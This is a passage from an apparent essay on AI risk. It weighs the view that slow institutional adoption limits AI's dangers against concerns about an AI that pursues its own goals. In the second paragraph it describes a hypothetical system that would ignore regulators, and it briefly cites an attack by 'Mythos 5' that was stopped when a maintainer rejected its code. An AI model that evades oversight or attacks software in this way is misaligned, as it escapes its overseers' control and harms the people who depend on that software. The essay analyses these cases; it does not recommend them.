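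Adoption has also sometimes been faster than expected. The leading AI companies' revenue in 2025 was nearly double what forecasters had predicted. But buying a subscription is much easier than reorganising a hospital, so this is only weak evidence against the view of Kapoor and his colleagues.

Part of the disagreement is about whose cooperation a system needs. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan mostly have in mind AI that people use for their own purposes, whose adoption depends on budgets, training and regulation. Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with a system that pursues its own goals and would ignore a regulator if it could. Even such a system might need particular people to cooperate. Mythos 5's attack, for example, got no further because the software's maintainer did not accept the code.

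Slow institutions also have drawbacks as a defence. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that accelerated technological change could leave no time for long deliberation or trial and error. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call for institutional reform and describe society's resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks. A hospital that is slow to adopt an AI system postpones its dangers as well as its benefits, but slowness gives a government no protection when it has to respond to an AI-assisted attack.
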